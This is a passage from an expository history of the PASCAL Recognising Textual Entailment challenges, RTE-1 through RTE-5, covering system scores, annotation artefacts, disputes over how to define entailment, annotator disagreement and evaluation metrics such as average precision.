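| Comparable documents | 150 | 83.3% | 70.0% |
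| Machine translation | 120 | 56.7% | 37.5% |
| Information extraction | 120 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 140 | 52.9% | 45.7% |
| Paraphrase acquisition | 50 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| Information retrieval | 90 | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Question answering | 130 | 49.2% | 42.3% |
| All settings | 800 | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| All except comparable documents | 650 | 52.9% | 44.8% |

Without the comparable documents, one of the two best systems in the challenge would have scored 52.9%, which is within the range expected from guessing. Dagan and colleagues suggest that when two reports cover the same story, sentences that look alike usually mean the same thing, as with "A Filipino hostage in Iraq was released" and "A Filipino hostage was freed in Iraq". In a false pair from this setting, T is about two brothers visiting a third in hospital, and H says that two members of the family are physicians.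 Counting the words that T and H share is enough to tell the true pair from the false one.

The organisers also cite a simple system from outside the challenge that used only word overlap. *Measuring the Semantic Similarity of Texts* (Corley and Mihalcea, 2005), the paper they cite for it, reports 54.5% accuracy with a fixed threshold and 56.8% after training on the development pairs. The organisers' own workshop paper gave 56.8%, but they later put the figure at 58%, which would make the system level with the winners. Corley and Mihalcea passed 58% only by adding measures of how close two different words are in WordNet, which brought accuracy to 58.3% with the fixed threshold and 58.9% with training. Even so, only two of the 25 full runs in the challenge beat 56.8%. Six of the groups had used some form of logical inference, and the organisers noted that the more sophisticated systems did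 not reliably do better.

The results look even worse on the F-measure. A system that labels every pair "true" has a recall of 1 and, on a balanced test, a precision of 0.5, which gives an F-measure of 0.67. No system was significantly better than this. Some found only 10% to 30% of the entailed pairs, because they labelled a pair "false" unless there was strong evidence of entailment. One of MITRE's two systems, which tried to prove H from T by logic with almost no background knowledge, found 11 of the 285 entailed pairs that it could process.

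However, the comparison with 0.67 makes the systems look worse than they were. The F-measure gives no credit for correctly rejecting a pair, which a system that always answers "true" never does. MITRE's better system had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.58, for an F-measure of 0.58, but its answers carried some information about the pairs, unlike a constant "true". On a balanced test, a system whose precision equals its recall needs an accuracy of 67% to match the constant answer's F-measure. The result therefore confirms that the systems were weak, but not that they were less informative than a constant answer.

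### When too much overlap meant false

The Madrid run scored 44.8% on the 650 pairs outside the comparable documents, which is below chance and unlikely to result from guessing. BLEU did worst on machine translation, the task it was designed for. In these settings, close similarity between T and H seems to have been a sign that the pair was false.

Bos and Markert, who also competed, noticed the same thing. Their paper in the PASCAL proceedings describes a variant of Monz and de Rijke's overlap score that also subtracts the weight of each word of H missing from T, so that it runs from −1 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. On the development pairs, a learning program found a single threshold of 0.16, with entailment above it and none below, so about 58% of the weight of H had to occur in T. When they analysed the test set in the same way, they found two thresholds. Pairs scoring between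 −0.20 and 0.92 tended to be true, but those above 0.92, where at least 96% of the weight of H occurs in T, tended to be false.

In one pair, the text (T) is "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France" and the hypothesis (H) is "Lyon is the capital of France". In another, Time Warner is described as the world's largest media and Internet company in T and as the world's largest company in H. In both pairs, every word of H occurs in T, but H omits a word or phrase that limits the claim.

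Dagan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the annotators selected pairs. They had to avoid a strong link between overlap and entailment and prefer nontrivial pairs. An annotator would tend to leave out an entailed pair in which H nearly repeats T, because it looks trivial, but keep a false pair of the same kind, because it looks like a good test. If enough annotators do this, most of the near-copies in the data will be false, even though nobody intended that.

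The pattern lowered the Bar-Ilan system's cws. The system was more confident when the words of H matched those of T more closely, so its most confident answers were often wrong. Its cws was 0.57, below its accuracy of 58.6%. The gap was wider on question answering, with a cws of 0.37 and an accuracy of 49.2%. Three quarters of the system's 331 errors overall were pairs it had wrongly accepted.

A comparison with MITRE's headline data suggests how much harder RTE-1 was than text that nobody had selected for difficulty. Bayer and colleagues trained a model from machine translation to match the words of headlines with those of their stories. Its scores predicted entailment in the headline data with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering "true", but they were barely better than chance on the RTE-1 development pairs. In the false headline pairs, the headline often had little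 in common with the story, whereas the RTE-1 annotators had looked for false pairs in which both texts were on the same subject.

It was reasonable for a test of inference to reduce the value of word overlap, but reversing it for near-copies was a mistake because a system could then gain points by rejecting any H that T almost repeats. This would be a serious fault in an application, where a passage that states the answer in the words of the hypothesis is usually the best evidence available. In the PASCAL proceedings, the Bar-Ilan group called the pattern "an artifact of this dataset". Researchers now use the term annotation artefact for any accidental pattern that lets a system guess answers without the intended inference.

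### What grammar and vocabulary could decide

The low scores could mean that the methods were wrong for the task or only that the programs carried them out badly. Two groups tried to find out which by having people do the work of a perfect program.

Lucy Vanderwende, Deborah Coughlin and Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research examined all 800 test pairs, as they describe in the PASCAL proceedings. For each pair, two linguists judged whether a perfect parser alone could show that it was true or false. They defined syntax broadly, to include working out who did what to whom, resolving pronouns within a sentence and recognising different constructions with the same meaning. In one text, Latvia "defeated World Cup semifinalist Turkey", and grammar alone is enough to accept "Turkey is defeated by Latvia" and reject "Latvia is defeated by Turkey". The most common change of construction, found in about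 24% of the data, turned a descriptive phrase into its own sentence. For example, "The Alameda Central, west of the Zocalo, was created in 1592" entails that the Alameda Central is west of the Zocalo.

The linguists concluded that syntax could decide 37% of the pairs, and syntax with a general thesaurus 49%:

| | Syntax alone | Syntax and thesaurus |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable as true | 78 (10%) | 147 (18%) |
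| Decidable as false | 217 (27%) | 244 (31%) |
| Not decidable | 505 (63%) | 409 (51%) |

Vanderwende, Menezes and Snow (2006) later put the shares slightly lower, at 34% and 48%, in *Microsoft Research at RTE-2*. They calculated that a system with a perfect parser and a thesaurus could reach 74% accuracy by deciding 48% of the pairs correctly and guessing right on half of the other 52%.

These estimates are probably optimistic. The two linguists agreed on only 72% of the pairs, and they mostly disagreed about whether syntax could show a pair to be false. Sometimes H clearly conflicts with the grammar of T, but often the two sentences have no structure in common. For example, one T is about an ambulance crew that found a kidnapped baby, and its H is "A baby girl bought an ambulance at a Melbourne shopping mall". A person sees at once that T doesn't mention buying, but the linguists were unsure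 whether a program could reliably detect this absence. Vanderwende and colleagues built a real system on these ideas for the 2006 challenge, and its accuracy on the new test pairs was 60.25%.

Bar-Haim, Szpektor and Glickman (2005), in *Definition and Analysis of Intermediate Entailment Levels*, sampled 240 test pairs, 60 each from information extraction, information retrieval, question answering and comparable documents. They defined two imaginary systems and worked out by hand what each would answer. The lexical system accepts H if every content word in it matches a word in T. The matching word can be the same word, a related form, a synonym, a more specific term or a word linked by a simple fact, such as that killing causes death. The lexical-syntactic system also requires the grammatical relations between the words of H to follow from those in T. It can rearrange constructions, resolve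 references and use paraphrases such as "Y joined X" for "X took in Y". Unlike the Microsoft linguists, Bar-Haim and colleagues gave every pair an answer, rejecting any H the system could not match.

| | Lexical | Lexical-syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed pairs accepted (of 118) | 52 | 59 |
| Other pairs wrongly accepted (of 122) | 36 | 10 |
| Precision | 59% | 86% |
| Recall | 44% | 50% |
| F-measure | 0.50 | 0.63 |
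| Accuracy | 58% | 71% |

Grammar helped mainly by preventing false matches. "Coyote shot after biting girl in Vanier Park" contains all the words of "Girl shot in park", so the lexical system accepts the pair, but the grammar shows that the coyote was shot, not the girl. The lexical-syntactic system corrected 29 such errors and introduced 3 new ones.

The 58% for perfect word matching is close to the 58.6% of the best real systems, at least one of which worked on words alone. This suggests that better dictionaries would not have helped such systems much on these pairs, though the false near-copies also lowered the lexical score. The sample is small and omits three of the seven settings, so the similarity may be partly luck. The 71% for the lexical-syntactic system is close to the Microsoft estimate of 74%, although the two groups treated undecided pairs differently. Yet this idealised system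 has an F-measure of 0.63, below the 0.67 for always answering "true" on a balanced test, which is another reason not to judge the 2005 systems by F-measure alone.

Neither imaginary system could accept more than half of the 118 entailed pairs, and both failed on the same 45. In one of these, T reports that the German SPD won 21.5% of the vote and the conservative opposition 44.5%, and H is that the opposition defeated the SPD. To accept this pair, a system has to compare the percentages and know that the larger share of the vote wins.

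For the entailed pairs, Bar-Haim and colleagues also recorded which kinds of knowledge helped to match H with T, even where the match remained incomplete. Paraphrases were needed most often, in 31% of the pairs, followed by changes of construction (19%) and synonyms (16%). They concluded that entailment systems would need large collections of paraphrases. Programs could already learn paraphrase rules from text, but a rule also has to fit the sentence a system applies it to, which it did not in the Drummondville example.

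## 2005 onward: the dispute over what counts as entailment

The programme of the Southampton workshop, in PASCAL's proceedings, scheduled a half-hour panel on what constitutes textual entailment. Two months later, the question was taken up by three linguists at PARC, where Condoravdi and colleagues had proposed their own entailment test in 2003. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) welcomed the challenge but objected that its pairs mixed several kinds of inference and that some involved no valid inference. They wanted the organisers to state which kinds of inference the task covered and to add pairs that tested each kind.

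They took PASCAL's aim to be testing knowledge of language separately from knowledge of the world because, in their view, nobody can hold a language program responsible for knowing what goes on in the world. But the organisers' April definition assumed "common background knowledge" as well as a common understanding of language, so the two groups disagreed partly about what the test was for.

### Four sources of inference

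Zaenen and colleagues asked what a trustworthy author commits to by writing a sentence. They distinguished three kinds of commitment in the text itself, and added world knowledge as a fourth, less clearly defined source of inference.

An entailment follows from what the author asserts just because of what the words mean. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", because murder is a kind of killing. Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John". The word "all" has a similar effect. If all companies must file annual reports, then all Fortune 500 companies must, although the conclusion is more specific than the premise. A program that only drops details or substitutes more general words will miss such inferences. Zaenen and colleagues pointed out that Dagan and Glickman's 2004 proposal had this limitation.

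A conventional implicature is something the author presents as not under discussion. The three linguists treat it as the same thing as a presupposition. They give the example of a report that Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty. The news is that he could face the death penalty, but the author is also committed to the claim that he sold the secrets. In many RTE-1 pairs, H restates a descriptive phrase like this from T. Negating a sentence doesn't remove its presuppositions, so "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the author to Bush having been right.

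Small differences in wording can change what a text commits its author to. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, whereas "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. In *Decomposing Semantic Inferences*, Cabrio and Magnini (2013) use an RTE-4 pair with a similar phrase as an example of entailment. T reports that Anthony killed himself and "so did Cleopatra, according to legend", with the help of an asp. H is "Cleopatra committed suicide". The author is committed to H if "according to legend" applies only to the asp, but not if it applies to the whole clause.

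A conversational implicature depends on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all were, but the author can add "In fact we fear that all of them are dead" without contradiction. Karttunen's "was able to attend" works the same way. Zaenen and colleagues accepted these inferences in a test that uses isolated sentences, unless the sentence itself cancels them. They admitted that some would be wrong in context, and thought a more developed test should distinguish them from other inferences.

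Implicatures can also block an inference. Korman and colleagues cite a pair from the RTE-5 guidelines in which T reports that 30 people were killed in a train accident and H is "27 people died in a train accident". H follows logically, since 30 deaths include 27. The guidelines do not count the pair as entailment, presumably because people take H to mean that only 27 died.

Zaenen and colleagues conceded that no test could do without world knowledge, since almost everything people write relies on a shared calendar and idea of space. They also thought it pointless to exclude fixed and widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They asked only for a more explicit definition of which knowledge counted.

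They expected researchers who used machine learning to object that, with enough data, systems would learn these distinctions without help. They doubted that this would happen soon, because the distinctions are subtle and do not correspond to differences in grammar. "Ames was a clever spy" entails that Ames was a spy, but "Ames was an alleged spy" does not. Nairn and colleagues, also at PARC, put some of the distinctions into a program. Their lexicon had 1,250 relevant verbs, of which they classified 400 on a first pass. About a third of the 400 committed the author to the truth or falsity of the clause that followed. For example, "Ed forgot to close the door" entails that Ed did not close it and presupposes that he meant to. "Ed did not forget to close the door" also presupposes that he meant to, but entails that he closed it. They left conversational implicatures out of the program, to be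 dealt with later.

### The disputed pairs

Zaenen and colleagues then went through examples from the RTE-1 development data. The annotators had marked all of the following as entailed:

| Text (shortened) | Hypothesis | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain | Green card is now difficult to receive | Something can become harder and still be easy |
| Hippos come into conflict with people quite often | Hippopotamus attacks human | A conflict need not be an attack |
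| A statement said to be from al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh | A U.S. citizen working in Riyadh has been kidnapped | The author reports the claim without vouching for it |
| South Korea won't change its plan to send 3,000 soldiers to Iraq | South Korea continues to send troops | It may not have sent any yet |
| Female employees are suing Wal-Mart, claiming it kept them out of management because they were women | Wal-Mart is sued for sexual discrimination | The inference needs specialised legal knowledge |
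| The White House failed to act on the domestic threat from al Qaida | White House ignored the threat of attack | One can fail to act on a threat without ignoring it |

These objections vary in strength. The one about South Korea is hard to answer, because a reader who concluded that troops were already on their way would be mistaken. The one about Wal-Mart is weak, since most newspaper readers know what discrimination is and would draw the inference. The label on the al Qaida pair reflects a policy more than a mistake. The annotators had also accepted a government claim as sufficient grounds for inferring that two out of three Americans are fat, and Dagan and colleagues later defended that label as an uncertain inference of the kind applications need.

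Zaenen and colleagues traced several of the problems to how the annotators had found the pairs. Two reporters may describe the same inaction by the White House but judge it differently. Neither sentence entails the other, although both entail that the White House did not act. Headlines also cause problems, because their writers expect people to read them with the story. The linguists proposed adding invented pairs to the news pairs to test each kind of inference directly. They admitted this was artificial, but thought that separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world was artificial in any case.

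They discussed nine of the 567 pairs in the development set and did not estimate how common such cases were. Their examples show that some labels were doubtful, but not that these labels affected the results much.

### Ordinary readers as the standard

By October 2005 the organisers had changed their definition. Under the April version, T entailed H if H could be inferred from T as people would typically interpret it. PASCAL's call for participation in RTE-2 used the "most likely true" wording instead. The April definition relied on ordinary people's understanding of the sentences, but left unclear who had to be able to make the inference and how certain it had to be. Under the new one, ordinary readers make the inference themselves, and a probable conclusion is enough.

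In their 2006 chapter on RTE-1, Dagan and colleagues use the new definition and explain that H need only be highly plausible "for most practical purposes". They also tell annotators to assume common knowledge of the news domain but not highly specific facts, an instruction missing from the guidelines printed in April. They call the relation between textual entailment and notions like presupposition a topic of ongoing research, and refer readers to Zaenen and colleagues. They do not explain why they changed the definition, so it is unclear whether the linguists influenced the change. It went against the linguists' proposal, since it made the reader's conclusion the standard, whatever kind of inference had led to it.

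Christopher Manning of Stanford University, whose group had competed in RTE-1, defended this standard. In the abstract of a talk, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) describes the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would, bringing to bear any necessary common sense knowledge". Manning's list of *Papers and publications* also includes a manuscript that replies directly to the PARC paper. Its title begins with the same three words as the PARC paper's and then describes such inference as hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it".

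Manning mainly argues that applications need the inferences ordinary readers make. Someone who searches for evidence that cell phones may affect male fertility should find a report that mobile phones can reduce a man's sperm count, although "phones" is the only word they share. A company that receives the complaint "My Squeezebox regularly skips during music playback" should be able to conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. Neither conclusion follows from grammar and word meanings alone. The first requires knowing that sperm count affects fertility, and the second requires knowing how people use a music player.

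Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in the same year with *Circumscribing is not excluding*. They argued that one can mark off the inferences that depend on language and still keep the others in the test. This fits what they had written in 2005 about Baghdad and Iraq, but fits less well with their treatment of the Wal-Mart pair, which they had listed among the examples that should not have been in the data.

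By this point the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. The linguists accepted that a test needs some world knowledge and that uncertain inferences can count. Manning accepted that the task has no sharp boundary. Dagan and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to separate linguistic knowledge from world knowledge, and that annotators might disagree about what is common knowledge. The remaining question was whether a pair should include any information beyond its label.

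There was a practical case for labelling the pairs in more detail, and some of the evidence came from Stanford. Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification*, an undated project page, divides the true pairs into "entailed" and "implied". A pair is entailed if there is no reasonable world in which T is true and H is false. If H repeats a claim that T only quotes, the pair is merely implied, because the speaker could be wrong. The group also sorted pairs by whether they required grammar, word meanings or something more, usually knowledge of the world. Almost all the true pairs that its system had confidently rejected required something more, which helped show where to look for the problem in a way that a single accuracy figure could not.

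Other researchers built tests around a single kind of inference. In a 2010 contest called Parser Evaluation using Textual Entailments, grammar alone was enough to decide every pair. Yuret, Rimell and Han (2012) argue that this makes annotation errors less likely. The contest also let researchers compare parsers built on different grammatical theories.

Magnini, one of the three founders of the challenge, eventually called for specialised data too. Cabrio and Magnini analysed 243 pairs from RTE-5, 117 of them entailed. They broke each pair into simpler pairs that isolate a single step, such as replacing a word with a synonym. They also classified the inferences as deductive (the conclusion must be true if the premises are), inductive (the conclusion is only probable) or abductive (the conclusion is a hypothesis that would explain the evidence). They found that many linguistic phenomena occurred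 in both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a program that learned from whole pairs would struggle to learn what each phenomenon contributed. This supports the linguists' view that labels alone would not be enough, at least with datasets of about a thousand pairs.

### Yemen and the problem of background knowledge

The pair about Yemen shows why "common background knowledge" is hard to define. The gold-standard label is entailment, but T only calls Yemen an Arab state and does not mention language. To accept H, "The national language of Yemen is Arabic", a reader has to assume something like "the national language of an Arab state is Arabic". That generalisation may not hold in every case, since Somalia belongs to the Arab League but most of its people speak Somali, but it makes H very likely.

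Dagan and colleagues did not let judges use the hypothesis itself as background knowledge. Otherwise, a judge who already knew that Arabic is Yemen's national language would have to accept that this followed from any text, even an unrelated one.

The organisers later had a general rule for such cases. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for RTE-7, allows annotators to use background knowledge as long as it does not establish H without T. If K stands for the background knowledge, the rule has two conditions:

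1. T and K together entail H.
2. K alone does not entail H.

The second condition does much the same work as Glickman and Dagan's requirement that the text raise the probability of the hypothesis. Both exclude hypotheses that a reader would accept anyway. The result depends on what K contains, however:

| Background knowledge (K) | Does H follow from T and K? | Does H follow from K alone? | Entailed under the rule? |
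|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Arab states | No | No | No |
| The national language of an Arab state is Arabic | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, and Yemen is an Arab state | Yes | Yes | No |
| The national language of Yemen is Arabic | Yes | Yes | No |

Many newspaper readers know that Yemen is an Arab state, so the official label in the third row is wrong if K includes everything they know. The rule gives the expected answer only if K is limited to what a reader needs in addition to T. An annotator then has to imagine not knowing the fact that T states and judge whether T would supply it.

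The rule also helps with an inconsistency that Zaenen and colleagues had found in the RTE-1 data. One text describes BSE as "the so-called mad cow disease", and the annotators accepted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. In another, Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana, talks about "Teen Spirit", and the annotators rejected the hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. Zaenen and colleagues asked why annotators could know what BSE stands for but not what "Teen Spirit" refers to.

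For BSE, the reader needs to know only what the letters stand for, and T supplies the link to mad cow disease, so the pair satisfies both conditions. Whether the "Teen Spirit" pair satisfies them depends on how one describes the missing knowledge. If K is the fact that Nirvana has a song called "Smells Like Teen Spirit", K alone entails H and the annotators were right to reject the pair. If K is only the fact that people shorten the title to "Teen Spirit", T still has to supply the connection with the band, and one could argue for accepting the pair.

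One way to avoid such arguments is to write down the missing knowledge. *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) does this for 150 problems taken from RTE data, with experts supplying the premises that the original pairs left out. A system receives T and K and has to decide only whether H follows. This makes the inference precise but no longer tests whether the system can find the relevant knowledge, which was part of what Manning wanted to measure.

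Writing down the knowledge an inference requires also does not settle whether it is knowledge of language or of the world. One pair discussed in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) requires a system to infer that a flooding river "overflows its banks". This could be part of the meaning of "flood" or a fact about rivers. The analysis searches WordNet's dictionary definitions for both kinds of knowledge.

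### What readers would be justified in inferring

Korman and colleagues, who include philosophers and information scientists, agree with the organisers that logic is the wrong starting point. In logic, a contradiction entails everything, so a text that contradicted itself would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Mathematical axioms also entail all their theorems, including those that nobody has proved yet, but a user who asks whether a theorem is true does not want a list of axioms in reply. They therefore prefer to define entailment by what readers infer, though they find faults in both of the organisers' definitions.

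The April 2005 wording is too loose for them, because it concerns what people *can* infer. With enough work, a mathematician can infer the theorem from the axioms. The later wording concerns what people *would* infer, and they test it with a series of counterexamples:

| Text | Hypothesis | Problem | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All your base are belong to us | The author is not a native English speaker | Readers infer this from the bad grammar, not from what the text means | The inference must go from the proposition that T expresses to the one that H expresses |
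| Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath | Charles does not have ablutophobia (an extreme fear of bathing) | This follows, but it would not occur to most readers | Readers need only be justified in inferring H |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | This is very likely, but the text leaves open who won | Readers must be justified in inferring H itself, not just that H is likely |

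Under their revised definition, T entails H if people who read T would typically be justified in inferring H from what T states.

The raffle is the most serious of these problems for the challenges. With one ticket, John's chance of losing is 0.999999, which is probably higher than the chance that Cardinal Posadas Ocampo died in the year of the shootout. Yet Korman and colleagues would reject the pair about John, and the RTE-1 annotators accepted the one about the cardinal. If both judgments are right, no probability threshold can define entailment. Glickman and Dagan's definition does not help either, because reading that John entered the raffle makes it much more likely that he lost.

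Korman and colleagues also define entailment relative to a group of users, because people differ in background knowledge. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for people who know that Tauranga is a city in New Zealand, but most people have never heard of it. Similarly, a search engine for chemists should treat "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate" and its formula as the same thing, while one for the general public should not. This definition specifies more precisely who Manning's "human" is. It also means that the same pair can have different correct labels in different applications, which is a problem for a contest meant to serve all applications with one set of labels.

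Their account also implies that entailment is not always transitive. For an ordinary reader, each line of a long proof may entail the next even though the first line does not entail the last. Uncertainty also builds up over a series of inferences. If each of seven independent steps has a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability that all seven are right is only 0.48. An entailment engine that links many small steps can therefore reach conclusions that no reader would accept.

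Korman and colleagues did not report testing their definition with annotators. The definition would probably settle few disputes, because annotators would still have to decide what a reader is justified in inferring. For example, Zaenen and colleagues could say that nobody is justified in inferring an attack from a conflict with a hippo, and a less strict judge could disagree.

### When readers go on disagreeing

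All these definitions refer to what people *typically* infer, which assumes that there is a typical response. The organisers of RTE-1 discarded pairs on which two judges disagreed. Dagan and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a richer set of labels, perhaps with many degrees of truth, might allow those pairs to be included again.

Discarding the pairs on which two judges disagree does not remove all the disagreement. Suppose that 80% of readers would accept a pair and 20% would reject it. Two judges chosen at random will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the pair has about a two-in-three chance of being kept. Even a pair that divides readers equally will be kept half the time. Its label will then appear unanimous, although it depends on which two people judged it.

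An alternative is to predict the spread of answers. *WHAT'S THAT SUPPOSED TO MEAN?*, a dissertation that Manning supervised, did this for veridicality, which is whether readers take an event in a text to have happened. Its program combines clues from words and context to predict how readers' judgments are distributed.

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied disagreement about inference in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took about 500 pairs from five datasets, including RTE-2, and collected some 50 judgments of each. People answered on a sliding scale instead of choosing a label. If people basically agreed and differed only through carelessness or in how they used the scale, their answers for each pair should form a single cluster. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a statistical model to the answers and found a substantial second cluster for about a fifth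 of the pairs. The disagreement persisted when they collected more judgments and when they varied how much context people saw.

For pairs like these, both a single correct label and an average are misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people rate a hypothesis at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 20 people rate it at 10. The average is 58, which suggests that people are unsure, although all of them have a fairly firm opinion. The majority label would be "entailed", and a system that reasoned like the other 20 people would be marked wrong. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty of the language models of the time did not match the disagreement among people. They proposed requiring systems to predict the whole distribution of human answers. Single labels are less of a problem for the other four fifths of the pairs, where one answer, even a hesitant one, can represent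 most readers.

Researchers now call this lasting disagreement human label variation, and it can be hard to tell apart from mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to explain their labels and later to judge whether the explanations, including their own, were valid. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected their own reasons for it, and as a legitimate alternative if they stood by them, even when others had chosen differently. A 2025 contest on learning from disagreement used this dataset and required systems to predict both the distribution of labels and the answers of individual annotators.

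People can also agree on a label for different reasons. In *LiTEx*, Hong and colleagues (2025) sorted annotators' explanations by whether they relied on the text (for example, its grammar, word meanings or implicatures) or on knowledge of the world. These categories resemble those Zaenen and colleagues proposed twenty years earlier, but Hong and colleagues apply them to each person's reasoning, so a single pair can belong to several categories.

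## 2006 to 2009: pairs from real systems, and a third answer

Many pairs in RTE-1 came from annotators looking for sentences that would make a good test. For the second challenge, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues wanted more "realistic" examples and based most of them on the output of actual systems (*The Second PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, 2006). They also reduced the seven application settings to four: information extraction, information retrieval, question answering and summarisation. Each supplied 200 development pairs and 200 test pairs. According to *Benchmarking applied semantic inference* (2014), RTE-2 consolidated the method that the later challenges built on.

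*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes how a question became a pair. The annotators took "How high is Mount Everest?" and a passage that a question-answering system had found on the web, in which an expedition team "was permitted to climb 8848m. high Mt. Everest" over 75 days. An annotator picked out "8848m" as the answer and used it to turn the question into a statement, "Mount Everest is 8848m high". This statement became H and the passage became T. T entails H, although T is about a climbing permit. The annotators also picked wrong answers of the right type, which gave them hypotheses that T did not support.

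The information extraction pairs came from real extraction systems run on news articles. Correct extractions became entailed pairs and incorrect ones became non-entailed pairs, and the annotators added others by hand. In one non-entailed pair, the text says an Italian digital rights group has asked the government to investigate Sony, and H is "Italy's government investigates Sony". For information retrieval, statements such as "robots are used to find avalanche victims" were entered into search engines, and texts were chosen from the results.

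Each summarisation pair began as two sentences with many words in common, usually one from a machine-written summary and one from the news reports it summarised. To make an entailed pair, the annotators deleted parts of H until T entailed the rest. The deletions probably made these pairs easier for systems that count shared words, because the shortened hypotheses contained mostly words from T, while the hypotheses of non-entailed pairs kept some unsupported material.

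T could still contain every word of H without entailing it. In one example from the organisers' call for RTE-2, which appeared as LINGUIST List's *16.3118, Confs*, T describes Arabic as the key language of the Arab world, in use from North Africa to the Philippines, and H is "Arabic is the primary language of the Philippines".

The organisers added a third judge for most pairs in RTE-2 and for all pairs from RTE-3 onward, and kept only the pairs on which the judges were unanimous. In RTE-3, any two judges agreed on 87.8% of the pairs on average, a kappa of 0.75, compared with about 80% and 0.6 in RTE-1. The organisers still had to discard 19.2% of the pairs for disagreement, because three judges are less likely to be unanimous than two. They then removed 9.4% of the rest as controversial, too difficult or too similar to other pairs.

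Most disagreements arose because H was more specific than T or stated as fact what T gave as someone's opinion. Some pairs with the second problem stayed in the dataset. In one, T reports that opponents of seal hunting "say it is vicious and endangers the species", and the gold-standard label for H, "Hunting endangers seal species", is entailment. Zaenen and colleagues had objected to this kind of label in RTE-1.

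### Average precision

Accuracy remained the main score. The second score was now average precision as researchers in information retrieval use it, in place of the confidence-weighted score of RTE-1. A system could rank all n test pairs from the most to the least likely to be entailed. If R of them are entailed, the score is

AP = (1/R) × Σ E(i) × (number of entailed pairs among the first i) / i, for i from 1 to n

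where E(i) is 1 if the pair at rank i is entailed and 0 if it is not. Non-entailed pairs therefore add nothing themselves, but they lower the contribution of every entailed pair ranked below them. Suppose that a system ranks five pairs, three of them entailed:

| Rank | Entailed? | Entailed so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
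| 4 | Yes | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.42, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.81. The score would be 1 if all three entailed pairs were at the top, and 0.48 if both non-entailed pairs were there instead. A random ranking of a large balanced test set scores about 0.5.

Unlike the RTE-1 score, average precision measures only how well a system places entailed pairs at the top of its ranking, which is what a search engine needs. It does not depend on the threshold between the system's two answers, so a system with a badly placed threshold can still score well.

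In the RTE-4 results, a Stanford run has a two-way accuracy of 61.4% but an average precision of only 0.44, which is worse than a random order would give. The group may have sorted its answers by something other than the likelihood of entailment.

### Longer texts

In RTE-1 and RTE-2, T was usually one or two sentences long. In RTE-3, the organisers included texts of up to a paragraph, about 17% of the test set, because they wanted systems to connect information across sentences. For example, one T introduces Aeschylus in its first sentence and mentions *The Persians* only in its last, as another of the well-known plays. To accept "'The Persians' was written by Aeschylus", a system has to work out whose plays the last sentence is about. Average accuracy was 58.7% on the long pairs and 61.9% on the short ones, a difference the organisers did not consider substantial.

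In 2008 the challenge moved to NIST, the US standards institute, as part of its new Text Analysis Conference. NIST ran it with CELCT, an Italian evaluation centre that had taken over coordination from Bar-Ilan the year before. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) describes a test set of 1,000 pairs, with texts of about 40 words on average. The organisers released no development set because they considered the pairs similar enough to those of RTE-3 for systems to train on the older data.

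For RTE-5, the annotators used passages of up to about 100 words, roughly what a reader would pick out as a unit, and left any typing and grammar mistakes in place. In *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues give the example of a long T about *The Grapes of Wrath* and the hypothesis that Steinbeck wrote the book. To infer this, a system has to recognise that the title in T's first sentence and "Steinbeck's epic novel", which begins the second, refer to the same book. That year the organisers also moved summarisation from the main task to a pilot in which systems searched whole documents, and they required competitors to test their systems with individual knowledge resources removed.

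The organisers filtered more heavily than before, discarding about 25% of the pairs for disagreement and another 20% as unsuitable. The unsuitable ones included entailed pairs in which H repeated the relevant part of T word for word. The rules now included this preference against copying, which had made near-copies a sign of non-entailment in RTE-1.

### Contradicted or unknown

The distinction between contradicted and unknown hypotheses matters to someone who asks a question. If a text contradicts the proposed answer, a system can reply "no", but if the text leaves the matter open, it should look for another text. The following pairs come from RTE-4 and RTE-5:

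| Text (shortened) | Hypothesis | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling food prices pushed UK inflation down to 1.1% | Food prices are on the increase | Contradicted | Prices cannot be falling and rising at once |
| British Airways, Europe's third-largest airline, is in merger talks with Iberia | Iberia is Europe's third-largest airline | Contradicted | Only one airline can be third |
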